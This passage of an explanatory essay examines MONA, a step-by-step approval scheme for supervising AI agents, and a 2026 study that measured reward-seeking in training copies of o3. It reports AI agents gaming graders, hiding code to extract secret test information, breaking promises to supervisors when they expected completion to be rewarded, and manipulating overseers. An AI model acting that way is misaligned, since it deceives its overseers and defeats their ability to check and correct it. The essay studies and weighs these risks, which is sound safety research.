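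Farquhar and colleagues propose limiting each step to a size that an overseer can judge accurately and that is too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm. They admit that for far more capable systems this limit might be severe and hard to estimate.

Smaller steps also take people more time to review. Suppose a job would take a person 40 hours and each review takes ten minutes. Reviewing hour-long steps takes under seven hours, but reviewing five-minute steps takes 80, twice as long as the job. During training, overseers can review a small sample of steps and still shape what the agent learns, but when the agent is doing real work, a sample leaves most steps unread, and one of those could be harmful.

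### Approving what nobody understands

People may approve a step because it looks plausible, as they did with faulty plans for everyday tasks. In Byrnes's example, an agent designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. To judge whether this is worth doing, an auditor would need to know much of what the agent has learned about the design.

The agent learns only from approval, so the auditor has to confirm that the question is reasonable and also distinguish it from thousands of similar ones that would achieve nothing. Requests for information are especially hard to judge. If the agent asks to buy a $225 laser-safety standard, saying it is unsure of a rule, the auditor can't easily tell whether it is really unsure.

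MONA's supporters can reply that the agent has no reason to develop a strategy its overseer can't follow, because that strategy would earn no extra approval. This argument holds only if overseers refuse to approve steps they don't understand. One reader of the blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, suggests telling overseers to mark down any leap in reasoning they can't follow, even a correct one. The rule is clear, but it would lead overseers to reject some of the agent's best ideas.

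An overseer could also get help from a stronger AI system, but would then have to know whether to trust it. Training on approval also teaches the agent to be convincing. Byrnes expects the agent's explanations to turn gradually into manipulation, though of a kind much less dangerous than trying to escape human control. An overseer who is persuaded to approve a useless step loses time, but a long hidden strategy could do lasting damage.

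### The cost of keeping the human plan

If an agent has better strategies than its overseer, making it follow the overseer's plan wastes some of its ability. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, it played a move that top players thought was a blunder and recognised as brilliant only after the game. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably have rejected it.

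Companies that drop human plans could therefore overtake those that keep them. Stuhlmüller and Byun saw this danger in 2022, conceding that training a whole system on its final results can almost always raise any single measure of performance and that this approach had already won out in image recognition and language processing. Byrnes thought supervising steps could hold the AI back so much that it would achieve nothing significant.

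The loss of performance may be smaller than this. An agent trained with MONA can outperform its overseer, because people can often recognise a good step they would not have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. For some work, such as forecasting decades ahead, final results arrive too late to train on, so supervising the process may be the only option.

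How much performance the safer method seems to lose also depends on what people measure. MONA's programming agent scored worse on the measure used in training but better on the hidden tests. A buyer who saw only the first score would choose the wrong agent, so competition could put the safer method at a disadvantage even when it does better work. Because measures can be bad, a reader of Ought's essay suggested instead that people might make better use of their limited supervision time by specifying the outcome.

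Another reader asked Farquhar and colleagues why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked so well. Shah replied that companies miss plenty of useful ideas, and that there was too little serious cheating in early 2025 to make MONA worthwhile. The second reason is weaker now, because METR reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. MONA is meant to discourage this kind of cheating, which involves preparation over several steps.

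### Following the plan for the grade

An agent may also follow a plan only because it expects to be graded on it. During a test, it would behave the same as an agent that follows the plan because its user wants it to.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They then trained these copies on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader and other parties preferred.

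Each comparison used two versions of the same copy. One learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other learned the reverse. During a programming task, both then promised a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, though they could complete the task only by using it.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
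|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy sometimes recalled in its written reasoning that leadership wanted honesty, but broke the promise because it expected the grader to reward a finished task. The gap was also much larger in the late copy on a second test, on falsifying reports.

The researchers found a similar trend in choices with no moral weight, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later copies sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

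The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, although the model trained to please users often appeared to favour the grader. *Physics of RL* offers a possible explanation for the trend in o3. In its simplified mathematical model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, presumably because pleasing the grader works in every task, unlike most other habits.

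None of the o3 copies had a plan to follow, but the promise resembles a plan step that gets in the way of finishing the job. A reward-seeking agent might make the billing backup when it expects someone to look for one and skip it when it expects someone only to count the records. Following the plan in tests would then be weak evidence that the agent would follow it unsupervised. The 9% figure also suggests that such an agent could be very obedient while it believed obedience earned the reward. A company could use this to control the agent, but only on steps the agent believed someone would grade.

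The study doesn't show that current agents follow plans for this reason. It covers one training run, mostly short programming tasks, and copies of o3 that had no safety training and were never released. The coding agents that skipped parts of their plans mostly did so in line with their habits, which they could do without believing anything about a grader.

MONA would not necessarily prevent reward-seeking either, since it also trains an agent to earn a score, but it should limit the agent's interest to the next approval. Byrnes doubts even this, because an agent that forms expectations about the future to predict what an auditor will like might come to care about the future itself. Training would not correct this as long as the agent's long-term aims kept leading it to steps that auditors approve.

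### What researchers have tested

The evidence is uneven, and the most capable models appear only in the study of reward-seeking.

| Part of the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Rewarding final results can teach an agent to cheat over several steps | Experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks, and a grid world |
| MONA can prevent this | The same experiments |
| Reinforcement learning can make a model side with its grader | One training run of o3, a leading model of 2025 |
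| Short steps keep a highly capable agent from pursuing its own long-term ends | Reasoning only |
| People can judge the steps of an agent more capable than they are | Reasoning only, with discouraging results from people reviewing a weak agent's plans |
| Human plans would cost too much to survive competition | Reasoning, and the past success of training on final results in other fields |

Even MONA's successes don't involve an agent more capable than its overseer. On the programming task, the agent and the overseer were the same model, and to leave the agent room to improve, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer. Shah acknowledged that this made the overseer stronger than the agent. The team also tried more realistic tasks but struggled to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. Shah expected this to be easier by 2025, but the main researchers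 had moved on to other projects.
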